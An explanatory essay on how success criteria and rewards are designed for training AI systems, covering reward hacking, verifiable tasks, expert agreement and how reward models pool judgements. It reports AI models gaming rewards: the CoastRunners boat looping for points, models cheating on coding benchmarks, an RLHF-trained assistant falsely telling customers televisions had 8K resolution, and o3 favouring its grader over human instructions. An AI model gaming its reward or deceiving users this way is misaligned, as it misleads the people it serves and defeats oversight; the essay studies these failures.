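# Success criteria for real-world AI tasks, and whether learning methods can supply them

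## How an AI system is told what counts as success

A success criterion is a rule that determines how well any attempt at a task did. Many AI systems need one because they learn by trial. The system tries something and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Chess comes with a criterion, but for most paid work, such as giving advice, doing research, maintaining software or running a business, somebody has to devise one, and a criterion that looks right today can reward actions that do harm a year from now. Researchers have looked for such criteria in people's behaviour, people's judgments of what is good, written lists of requirements, events measured in the world and simulated events.

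### The training loop

The method is reinforcement learning. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, set it out for language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots. One turn of the loop goes like this:

1. The model receives a prompt and produces several responses to it.
2. A reward function gives each response a single number, the reward.
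3. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that fix its behaviour, so that responses with a high reward become more probable.

Then the loop starts again with another prompt. What changes from turn to turn is the policy, the system's rule for choosing what to do. In a language model the policy is a set of probabilities over possible next words. Training looks for the policy π that makes this quantity as large as possible:

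$$U(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{c}\,r(x,y) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\right]$$

Here x is a prompt, y is the response and r is the reward. The second term measures how far the policy has drifted from the model it started as, and the constant c sets how heavily that drift counts against the reward. Designers include this term partly to keep the model's language fluent and partly because they do not fully trust the reward.

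The policy learns only from differences in score. A common version of the algorithm compares several responses to the same prompt, and if they all earn the same reward, the comparison comes out at zero and the policy doesn't change. Clay and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately silly task, getting a model to produce a particular film quotation. The reward was 1 if the quotation appeared and 0 otherwise, less a penalty for rambling. A model that already produced the quotation about 3.5% of the time learned the task after some 40 steps of no apparent progress. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned it, because it rarely produced a success for training to reinforce. Partial credit for near misses can help a model overcome this problem, so a criterion that distinguishes a bad attempt from a slightly better one is much more useful to a learner than pass or fail alone.

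The numerical reward is the policy's only information about what the designer intended. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) illustrates this with a small experiment. The model gets six digits and a table for replacing each digit with a pair, so the right answer is twelve digits long. A verifier, meaning a program or model that decides whether an output meets a stated requirement, then checks only the last pair. A response with ten wrong digits followed by two right ones therefore receives the same reward as a perfect response.

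The last two terms are proxy and reward hacking. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants, and reward hacking is scoring well on the reward while failing at what it was meant to measure. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines the idea formally and illustrates it with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. If the robot's reward counts only the attic, then cleaning the attic alone (reward 1, true value 1) beats cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen (reward 0, true value 2). This proxy is hackable because it ranks the two behaviours in the wrong order. If the reward counts both the attic and the bedroom, it still omits the kitchen, but it never ranks a worse result strictly above a better one. Leaving things out is therefore sometimes harmless, though the paper proves that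 harmless cases are much rarer than one would hope.

### Tasks that come with a score and tasks that do not

The rules of chess define what counts as winning, so nobody has to decide it separately. Formal proof is similar. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learned to write proofs in Lean, a programming language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. AlphaProof proposes a step, Lean carries it out, and AlphaProof loses a point for each step, which favours short proofs. An attempt ends when the proof is finished or time runs out. The team turned about a million problems in ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements for AlphaProof to practise on. Some translations were unfaithful to the original problem, but this did not matter for training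 because a mistranslated problem is still a definite statement to prove or disprove.

A verifiable task is one whose result a program can check in this way, and that result can now be too long for anyone to read. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The proof was roughly 17 million lines of Lean. The non-profit that develops Lean ran the checker and declared full confidence in the proof the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

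Even formal proof checking requires a little human judgement. Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that the statement expresses the intended problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reported that when OpenAI announced a proof that Yang-Mills theory, a framework of particle physics, rests on sound mathematics, five outside physicists checked that the Lean version matched the actual problem. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page proof in ordinary language. They could still vouch for the result, because confirming that the formal statement is the right one is a far smaller job than checking the proof.

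It is hard to define success for a request like "help me choose a television". *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates a marketplace for such requests. An assistant can see a table of features and prices for three products. A customer who cannot see the table asks about the products and then buys one or none. The researchers had to write a formula to measure how well the customer did. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that lacks the feature the customer needed scores −1. Buying one that has it scores the lowest price among the suitable products divided by the price paid, so a suitable television at twice the lowest price scores 0.5.

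The formula is sensible, but it does not follow from the request. A good salesperson might give credit for a better picture, or might give a worse than neutral mark for sending a customer home without a television when a suitable one was in stock.

The instruction "Run this shop" is even less precise. This month's profit is easy to measure, but an AI manager could raise it by letting the stock run down and skipping repairs. Profit over ten years is closer to what an owner wants, but owners also care about their staff and their reputation in the neighbourhood, and few have worked out how much profit they would give up for either. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of written scoring criteria, places the vast majority of real-world tasks in this category, where no program can verify that the work is correct.

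### The boat that would not finish the race

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes the standard example in AI, an agent trained to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around it. The researchers assumed that points would reflect racing well, so they trained the agent to maximize points. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it turned in a wide circle and knocked over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet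 it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

The targets were a form of partial credit, which helps a model learn a task it almost never completes. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives this diagnosis, explaining that rewards along the way speed up learning but can change which behaviour gets the most reward unless they have a particular mathematical form. A designer who rewards only the final result may give the model too few rewards to learn from, but rewarding steps towards that result may lead the model to pursue the steps instead.

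Language models train on proxies of the same kind. According to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), user ratings usually stand in for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and unit tests (small programs that check whether code behaves as expected) for working software. As models have advanced, their ways of exploiting these proxies have grown more elaborate. In June 2026 Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, used an auditor model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a benchmark of software repairs. The auditor classified 63% of the successful attempts as cases where Claude had looked up a known fix instead of working one out.

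Developers can reduce such figures. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reported results from a newer benchmark by the security start-up Gray Swan. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1% of the time, while models from several other developers cheated at least 10% of the time. The two tests differ too much for their results to show a trend. Gray Swan also points out that an agent has many chances to cheat in a day of ordinary work, so even a low rate adds up.

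### Four conditions for a workable criterion

A criterion must meet four conditions to be fit to train on. It must be valid, meaning it tracks what people want from the task; agreed, meaning competent judges accept it; timely, meaning the score arrives soon enough to learn from; and robust, meaning it stays valid when a system is trained to score well on it. A criterion can fail any one of these conditions while meeting the others.

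Take validity. Engineers widely regard a suite of unit tests as the most reliable reward for programming tasks, and the tests give a result quickly. But the Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, found tests with typing errors built into the output they expected, as it reports in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). Correct code fails such a test. Locking the test away from the agent would not help, because the fault was there before any training began. (Strictly, a criterion that was never valid has no validity for training to destroy, so the conditions are not fully independent.)

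The television formula falls short on agreement, because another competent adviser could reject it and write a different one, and nothing in the customer's request would show which adviser was right. The formula does serve a buyer who wants one feature at the lowest price. It gives a score as soon as the purchase is made, and an assistant cannot raise that score by talking, because the score depends on the product table and the price paid.

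A training run cannot wait two years to ask each buyer whether a television was a good choice, though most people would accept the answer as a fair measure, and sales talk would have little influence on someone who had watched the set every evening since. The customer's rating at the end of the conversation is available in time, and it serves as the reward in some uses of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the family of methods that train on people's judgements. Liang and colleagues tested this approach with a language model playing the customers. Ratings rose steadily through training while the customers' true results fell below zero. In one exchange, the trained assistant claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer needed, when neither did.

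The boat's score failed on robustness. Points presumably tracked good racing fairly well for human players, who mostly try to finish the race, and OpenAI's researchers included the game in an internal benchmark on that basis. The score was available at every moment of play. It stopped tracking good racing only when training searched for whatever behaviour raised it most.

The Qwen Team uses a similar scheme with three headings, which are scalability (whether the signal can be produced in bulk), faithfulness to what the user intended, and robustness. It finds that most existing methods manage two of the three. Unit tests are easy to run in bulk and fairly hard to fool, but they check only a small part of what the user meant. AI judges are also easy to run in bulk and cover more, but a model that keeps improving learns to exploit them. Expert reviewers do well on faithfulness and robustness,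 but there are not enough of them. That shortage is largely a problem of timeliness, since experts cannot write a million verdicts as fast as a training run needs them. The scheme has no heading for agreement. Perhaps a programming team can manage without one because it can usually treat a single user's intention as the standard, which a shop with an owner, employees and customers cannot do.

### What people want, how to measure it, and what the system learns

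People arguing about AI systems that go wrong often confuse three questions: what people want, how to measure it, and whether the trained system ends up pursuing it. The boat example shows why it helps to separate them. The researchers knew they wanted the boat to finish the race, but they measured this badly. The learning algorithm itself worked well, and Krakovna and colleagues remark that an exploit like this is a good sign from the point of view of someone building learning algorithms. They therefore distinguish the design of the algorithm from the design of the reward. They add that better algorithms make the reward matter more, because a strong learner will find a loophole that a weak one misses.

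A system can also fail when its success criterion is right. Rogero cites a 2018 study of image models trained to detect pneumonia from chest scans. Some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others, so the models picked up on which hospital a scan came from, and they did much worse on scans from unfamiliar hospitals. Rogero counts this as reward hacking, but it fits better under the question of what a system learns. The models were correctly scored on whether they could tell scans with pneumonia from scans without it, but they found another way to do well on the examples they had.

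In a more recent experiment on the same question, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, gave OpenAI's model o3 beliefs about what its users, its developers and its grading program each preferred. They then observed what it did when human instructions and the grader conflicted. By Rogero's account, o3 strongly favoured the grader, and increasingly so as training went on. Such a model behaves well as long as the grader is right. The concern here is what people want from an open-ended task and how anyone could measure it, rather than the large, separate question of whether training can produce a system that cares about the aim behind the score.

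## Whether an open-ended task can have an agreed measure of success

Two of the four conditions, validity and agreement, assume that people could say what a good result looks like if asked carefully enough. The best-known argument that they sometimes can't comes from city planning. In "Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning" (1973), the design theorist Horst Rittel and the planner Melvin Webber divided problems into "tame" and "wicked" ones. Solving an equation and finding a checkmate in five moves are tame problems. Choosing a motorway's route, setting a tax rate and fighting street crime are wicked, by which Rittel and Webber meant something like treacherous.

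### The argument that some problems cannot be scored

Rittel and Webber list ten properties of wicked problems. Four of them bear directly on whether anyone could write a success criterion:

1. A wicked problem has no definitive statement. To know what information a solver needs, one must already have a solution in mind.
2. It has no stopping point. Solvers stop when they run out of time, money or patience.
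3. Its solutions are better or worse, never true or false, and people with different interests rate them differently.
4. It allows no free second try. Every attempt changes the situation and leaves traces that nobody can undo.

Anyone designing a score for such a problem has no settled statement of what is wanted, no natural point at which to measure the result, no fact to check the score against, and no harmless failures to learn from when correcting it. Rittel and Webber were writing about public policy and drew no conclusion about machine learning. How far their argument applies depends on the task, so it helps to try it on three very different ones: a patch (a small change to a program that fixes a bug), an answer to a patient's question, and a national plan to cut greenhouse gas emissions.

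A bug report often does not fully define the problem to be solved. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 repair jobs from public Python projects. A model is given the bug report and writes a patch, which hidden tests then check. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 jobs that the company's model o3 did not reliably solve. At least six engineers reviewed each job, and they found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the jobs, the tests accepted only one particular way of writing the fix. One test required a function named `get_annotation`, which the bug report never mentioned, so a correct fix under any other name failed. In 18.8%, the tests checked for things nobody had asked for. For instance, one programmer's original change had fixed three bugs, and the tests covered all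 three, but the model was given a description of only one.

One more sentence in the bug report would fix most of these. A patient's question takes more work. Someone who asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen every day has left out their age, kidney function and other medicines, and a good doctor asks about those before answering. The doctor can't look up how much pain this patient would accept to lower the risk of a stomach bleed, but the patient can usually say.

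Adding detail to the emissions plan means favouring some remedies over others. In Rittel and Webber's example, people who trace poverty to a lack of jobs have already half-chosen a different remedy from those who trace it to poor schooling. Similarly, a minister who blames emissions on cheap fuel is likely to favour a fuel tax, while one who blames a lack of trains is likely to favour building railways. In *Before superintelligent AI can solve major challenges*, Richard Socher, who runs the AI company you.com, describes a project he worked on that trained an AI planner to set taxes in a simulated economy. Its target was equality multiplied by productivity. Under that formula, an 11% rise in productivity makes up for a 10% fall in equality, but a request for a good tax system doesn't specify that rate of exchange. Socher's own concern is what the formula omits, since the planner could have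 met its target while ruining the environment.

The lack of a stopping point seems merely inconvenient by comparison. Someone has to choose a date for measuring the result, but the task need not end then. Software maintainers can judge a patch on the day it arrives, and a government can judge an emissions plan by the tonnes emitted in 2035. That year is arbitrary, and a plan that looks good then may look poor in 2050, but companies also close their accounts on an arbitrary day each year and find the figures useful.

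A learner can use a judge's opinion about which of two software patches is better, because the reward is a number and answers don't have to be true or false. The difficulty is that people with different interests rate solutions differently. Whether a patch removes the bug is a matter of fact, and programmers disagree mainly about how clean the code is. A medical answer can involve both fact and judgment. The maximum safe dose is a fact, but doctors may differ on whether to send someone to a clinic today or suggest waiting a week. A coal miner and the owner of a house on a low-lying coast could accept the same forecasts for a set of emissions plans and still rank the plans in opposite orders.

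The three tasks differ most in whether an attempt can be repeated. A programmer can run a patch a thousand times on a disposable copy of the program. A doctor can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point, but thousands of patients ask similar questions, so a health service can learn from the average result. A country can't go through the 2030s again with a different energy policy. Rittel and Webber remark that nobody can build a motorway to see how it works and then easily correct it. Since the training loop compares several attempts at the same prompt, a learner could practise on real patches but not on real national energy policy.

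The sceptical argument is therefore nearly sound for the emissions plan and mostly fails for the patch. It is partly sound for the medical answer, and how sound depends a good deal on the question.

### Splitting the work into parts that someone can check

One reply is that even a wicked problem has tame parts. An engineer can check that the emissions figures in a climate plan add up, that the country could obtain the steel it needs, and that the new power lines could carry the load, even though nobody can compute whether the plan is good. A program could score a plan on each of these checks.

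*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to office work. Its 1,320 tasks span 44 occupations and are based on the real work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Each task requires a finished product and would take an expert about seven hours on average. The team defined each problem in advance, supplying the full request and up to 38 reference files, so the model never had to find out what the job was. They count this as a limitation, because finding that out often takes effort at work, and models did worse when given less context.

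A more direct test of the reply is whether a piece of work can pass on its parts and still fail as a whole. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tabular data no longer resembles its training data. Each agent had six days, \$3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments and open web access. The papers' original authors then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference.

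The agents managed all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing machines and supplied code to reproduce every result. A program could check most of that. The authors still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One objected that the agent had hand-picked the traits it studied. The other objected that the agent had tried a few signals inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could. Checking each step separately would not have caught these flaws, because they involve which experiments were worth running and how much a result can support.

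Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had also already answered the question in their own way. A second run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, failed in much the same way. Some of the failure was easy to check, since both papers exceeded the page limit. But splitting the task left out the judgement that the authors cared about most.

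### Whether checking is easier than doing

A different reply grants that somebody must judge the whole, and holds that judging is cheap. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, points out that a sudoku takes a long time to solve and moments to check. A team of engineers may need years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, while almost anyone can see whether the site works. Wei proposes a "verifier's law", by which the ease of training an AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Five properties make a task verifiable:

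- everyone agrees what a good solution is;
- checking one solution takes seconds;
- many solutions can go through the check at once;
- the result tracks the quality of the solution closely;
- the check can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them.

The items on the list cover agreement, timeliness and validity, but not robustness. Being able to rank solutions provides the partial credit that helps a learner get started. Wei expects AI to solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean would be a result of this sort.

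Some preparation can improve the asymmetry of a task. A competition problem in mathematics becomes trivial to check once the marker has the answer key, and a set of tests makes many programs similarly easy to check. This is probably the most useful part of the argument for anyone devising a criterion, because an expert can do the slow work once and a program can reuse it many times.

But Wei also gives cases where checking an answer takes longer than producing it. Checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing the essay. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but it would take years to find out whether it is good for people. These cases look a lot like advice and research, two of the tasks that most need a criterion.

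The evidence for the law also has a selection problem. Wei observes that AI has solved most benchmarks and that most benchmarks are easy to verify, but adds that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. Researchers therefore have few results from hard-to-verify tasks to compare. The belief that checking a solution is easier than finding one has a similar problem, because it owes much to NP, roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Outside that class, checking can be harder than finding. For example, writing a program that eventually stops takes one line, but no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will stop.

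John Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, argues that checking quality is usually hard in ordinary life, and traces much of the disagreement with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to this question. Wentworth predicts that thorough research on any one household object, such as a keyboard or a refrigerator, would usually reveal a flaw that makes life worse and would have been worth paying to avoid. Buyers don't know which features matter, so they never notice the flaw. Because it doesn't affect sales, the manufacturer has no reason to fix it. If this is right, people who delegate work to an AI will often accept bad work because they don't know what to check.

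The discussion beneath the essay gives the example of buying a refrigerator. To check that a particular refrigerator is the best choice, a buyer would need a test for "best for me, by my own long-term values", and hardly anyone could write one. What people say they want and what they choose in the shop both differ from what they would be glad of years later. Even a perfect simulation of the buyer wouldn't help without a rule for extracting the answer from it. Success can also be hard to judge afterwards. If a hundred people each make one part of a product that doesn't work, the person who made one connector may never learn whether that connector was at fault.

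People who trust the asymmetry have two good answers. First, a client can refuse work that is hard to check and ask for an easy-to-check version, as a programmer does when sending back unreadable code. Second, finding a fault may take an expert weeks, but confirming one that someone else has pointed out is often quick. For example, a critic who claims that a program has a security hole can prove it by breaking in. One commenter on the essay adds that when they learn more about popular products, they mostly discover good ideas they had missed, and that a buyer with an hour to spend wants a good refrigerator but doesn't need the best one.

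These answers work well for the security hole because everyone already agrees that a break-in is bad. They help less with the refrigerator, where a critic can point to a noisy motor but can't show that the noise will come to bother this buyer. A sudoku is easy to check because it comes with rules. Easy checking makes a standard easier to apply, but someone still has to supply the standard. How often ordinary goods hide serious flaws is a factual question, which a researcher could settle by studying randomly chosen products. The participants in the discussion thought such a test was feasible but very costly.

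### What a reward can express

Even when people know what they want, a reward may not be able to express it. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that every goal amounts to maximizing the expected total of some number received. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested a strict version in which the reward must be Markov, meaning that it depends only on the present situation, the action taken and where it leads, regardless of what came before.

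"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" considers three ways of stating a task: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the sequences of events that a policy might produce. For each, it proves that some tasks have no matching Markov reward. In one very simple example, an agent on a grid must always move in the same direction, and any of the four directions will do.

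A writing task with the same structure makes the reason easy to see. A client wants a document in two passages and will accept British or American spelling, as long as both passages use the same one. The reward scores each passage without looking at the other. Let b₁ and a₁ be the rewards for British and American spelling in the opening passage, and b₂ and a₂ the rewards in the closing one. The two consistent documents earn b₁ + b₂ and a₁ + a₂, and the two mixed ones earn b₁ + a₂ and a₁ + b₂. Then

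$$(b_1 + b_2) + (a_1 + a_2) = (b_1 + a_2) + (a_1 + b_2)$$

whatever the four numbers are. If both consistent documents beat both mixed ones, the left side would have to be larger than the right, and it never is. No choice of rewards expresses the client's quite ordinary wish.

Abel and colleagues generated random tasks in small artificial environments, most with four situations and three actions, and in nearly every setting they found some tasks that no Markov reward could express. The share that a Markov reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike, which the spelling example would suggest. They also devised an efficient algorithm that, given a task and its environment, either constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists. However, the algorithm needs an exact description of the environment, and even if each of two environments has a suitable reward,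 there may be no single reward that works in both.

The spelling problem disappears if the reward depends on the whole document. In the loop at the start of this reference, r(x, y) scores a complete response, so a designer can give consistent spelling a high score. The limit matters again when designers reward steps one at a time, as they do when success is too rare to learn from.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which preferences a reward can express. If the reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, four conditions are enough, and they are the ones that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used to define rational choice:

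- Completeness: for any two prospects, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to the same toss for a banana or chocolate.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble on A and C is exactly as good as B.

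A Markov reward needs a fifth condition, about how an event changes the value of what follows. The spelling client's preferences violate it, because British spelling in the opening passage reverses the client's preference about the closing passage. Bowling and colleagues note that adding memory to the agent's description of its situation resolves such examples.

Open-ended tasks can also violate the four older conditions. Completeness fails when somebody has no view about how two goods compare, and Bowling and colleagues cite the case of justice and mercy. They also consider a driverless taxi that should be safe, punctual and energy-efficient. A single number can combine these goals at any fixed exchange rate, but someone has to choose the rate. Goals with a hard limit are more difficult. Suppose a minister wants to cut emissions as cheaply as possible while keeping the expected number of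 heated homes above a minimum. Bowling and colleagues use a small constructed example to show that such goals can break both independence and continuity, because no saving makes up for even a small breach of the limit. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives exact conditions for three kinds of hard case: tasks with several objectives, tasks that are sensitive to risk, and "modal" tasks, which concern what could happen as well as what does.

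In practice, a designer can often approximate a limit closely enough by setting a very large penalty for crossing it. The mathematics rules out fewer criteria than one might expect. Whether a reward can express what is wanted depends mostly on the people setting the task, whose preferences may not be as orderly as a reward requires.

### How often experts agree

Researchers can measure how much competent judges agree. Software is a good place to start because code changes can be scored automatically, as the tests in SWE-bench Verified do, and also judged by a maintainer, a programmer who looks after a public project and chooses which changes to merge into it.

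In March 2026 a team of researchers reported on how well the two match. They recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by AI models for 95 tasks. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025. The researchers also included 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers didn't know where any patch came from. For each one they decided whether to accept it or request changes, gave their main reason, and estimated its progress towards being fit to merge.

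The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human patches. The team took this as a measure of noise in the reviewing and divided every model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged about 24 percentage points below the automatic ones, compared with about 35 points without it. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the bug.

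The gap between the automatic score and the maintainers' decisions affects estimates of how long a job AI can do. Judged by the automatic score, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half the time on jobs that take a person about 50 minutes, but the maintainers' decisions put that length at about 8 minutes. The team also found that scores based on the maintainers' decisions rose 9.6 points a year more slowly from model to model than the automatic scores. This result was weak, because the difference fell to about 4 points a year and was no longer statistically significant when they counted only the models that led the field on release.

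The study favoured the models in one respect, because maintainers ignored missing tests, which they would normally ask for. But each model had only one attempt, while a human contributor can revise a patch after a reviewer's comments. The team assumed that a maintainer would reject every patch that failed the automatic tests. A small check supported this, as the tests rejected a valid fix on only 1 of 27 tasks. However, OpenAI found faulty tests in 59.4% of the tasks it audited. Those were tasks that a strong model kept failing, which are more likely to have faulty tests, and the 27 tasks were not a random sample either. If the tests do reject many good patches, the true gap is smaller than 24 points. The models are also old now, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current ones.

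The 68% figure is about people, so it will not go out of date in the same way. The projects' maintainers had already accepted these patches once, and about a third failed on a second review. A model whose patches were exactly as good as accepted human work would have scored 68%. Whether a maintainer would merge a patch depends on which maintainer reviews it and when, so it is not a single criterion.

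Differences of opinion are not the only possible explanation for the shortfall. With only 47 patches, the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from about 55% to 81%. Standards may also have changed since the original merge, and the reviewers lacked the automatic checks they normally work with. The shortfall also looks smaller when measured by estimated progress. Maintainers rated the human patches as 90% of the way to mergeable on average, and put about 85% of them at 80% or better. They seem to have agreed fairly well that the work was good, but less well on whether it was good enough. This is encouraging for training, because a learner can use a graded score even when judges use different thresholds for success.

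Academic reviewing shows the same pattern more severely. Kirgis and colleagues recount how NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent the same papers to two separate committees in 2014 and again in 2021. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and about half the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had run again. Both figures can be true because most of the agreement is about which papers to reject. Suppose each committee accepts 25 papers out of 100 and they have half of those in common. Then each accepts about 12 that the other rejects, which makes about 25 disagreements. Two committees can therefore agree on 75% of decisions even when a paper accepted by one has only about an even chance of being accepted by the other.

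In the shadow reviews of the two AI-written papers, human and AI judges named many of the same faults but differed over how much each one mattered. The human authors treated the hand-picked data as damning. The AI reviewers mentioned it in a long list of minor complaints, and the agents gave it no special attention. Since both papers were poor, Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the AI reviewers could distinguish good papers from bad ones or would have rejected any paper.

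For general office work, Patwardhan and colleagues asked experts in each occupation to compare unlabelled pieces of work, usually one by a person and one by a model. Pairs of experts agreed 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time. Two people choosing at random would agree about half the time, depending on how ties are counted, so 71% is well short of consensus. The method is also slow, since each comparison took an expert more than an hour.

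In medicine, OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) scores answers against criteria that 262 physicians helped write. Physicians disagreed fairly often about whether an answer met a given criterion, and OpenAI defended its automated grader by noting that it matched physicians about as well as they matched one another. That is a sensible aim for a grader, but a grader can achieve it without resolving any of the disagreement. Developers now use criteria of this kind to train models as well as to test them.

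What to make of 71% depends on why the experts differ. Suppose each task has one right verdict and every expert finds it with the same probability q, independently of the others. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.71$$

which gives q of about 0.82. A majority of three such experts would be right about 92% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues did use three graders for each piece of work, and on this account more graders would fix most of the problem. But perhaps one expert prefers a short report and another a thorough one, and both are judging perfectly. Then a larger panel gives a steadier answer without giving a truer one. It reports what most of the panel likes. The agreement rate alone can't distinguish the two cases, though asking the same expert twice would help, since noise makes people disagree with themselves.

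### How pooling settles a disagreement without anyone deciding it

Training on human judgements usually means pooling them. Many people each compare two outputs and choose one, and developers fit a single reward to all the choices, generally through a reward model, which predicts how people would score an output. In "Distributional Preference Learning" (2023), Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved that when the judges want different things, the fitted reward ranks outputs by a voting rule called the Borda count. An output's Borda score is the share of judges who prefer it to each alternative, added up over all the alternatives.

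In a hypothetical group of judges, sixty per cent rank answer A above B above C, and the other forty per cent rank B above C above A. The table gives the share of judges who prefer each row's answer to each column's answer.

| | over A | over B | over C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.4 |

B wins, although 60% of the judges put A first and A beats each of the others in a head-to-head vote. Training would push the model towards B.

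The reason lies in how developers fit the reward. The usual method assumes that the chance of a judge preferring output i to output j is σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where r is the reward and σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the rewards are equal. If every pair comes up equally often, the best fit satisfies, for each output i,

$$\sum_{j \neq i} \sigma(r_i - r_j) = \sum_{j \neq i} p_{ij}$$

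where pᵢⱼ is the share of judges who really prefer i to j. The right side is the Borda score. The left side is larger for an output with a larger reward, so the two orders must match. In the example, the fitted reward predicts that B beats A in about 58% of comparisons, when in fact B wins 40% of them. The method has room for only one scale of quality. Everybody prefers B to C, while A beats C only 60% of the time, and the best single scale that accommodates both facts puts B on top.

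The result is defensible. 40% of judges rank A last and none rank B last, so B may be the better compromise. If A is a joke that most people enjoy but a large minority find offensive, many companies would deliberately choose B. A majority vote would have ignored that minority, so it isn't obviously fairer.

Nobody chose this way of combining the judgements. The developers may believe they are measuring quality, and the judges were never told that their answers would be counted as votes. The outcome also depends on C, even though no judge ranks it first. If C is removed from the comparisons, A wins by 60 to 40. Whoever decides which outputs the judges see can therefore change the winner without changing anyone's preferences. Collecting more judgements doesn't help, because a million judges divided in the same proportions would produce the same scores.

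Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the data, such as a judge's own values or instructions. Some judges may have been told to reward helpfulness and others to reward harmlessness. They propose having the model predict a range of scores for each output instead of the usual single number. A wide range shows that something missing from the data is dividing the judges. In an experiment that combined judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, choosing outputs by the low end of the range made the reward less likely to favour harmful answers to prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards.

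Such a range can show a developer that 40% of the judges would hate answer A while the other 60% would prefer it. The developer then has to decide whether the dislike should outweigh the preference, but can at least tell both groups which rule decided the outcome.

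## What happens when an imperfect measure is optimised

Training a system to raise a number can make results worse, even when people have decided what a good result is and the number rises and falls with the quality of the results.

A shop has 100 hours of staff time a week. It spends x hours on selling and y hours on upkeep, meaning repairs, cleaning and checking the stock. The owner cares about both, and an extra hour on either is worth less the more hours it already gets. Logarithms have this property, so let the true value of a week be

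$$V = \ln x + \ln y, \qquad x + y = 100$$

An AI manager's reward is x alone, perhaps because the till records selling and nothing records upkeep. Training moves the manager down this table:

| Hours of selling (the reward) | Hours of upkeep | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 7.38 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.82 |
| 80 | 20 | 7.38 |
| 90 | 10 | 6.80 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 |

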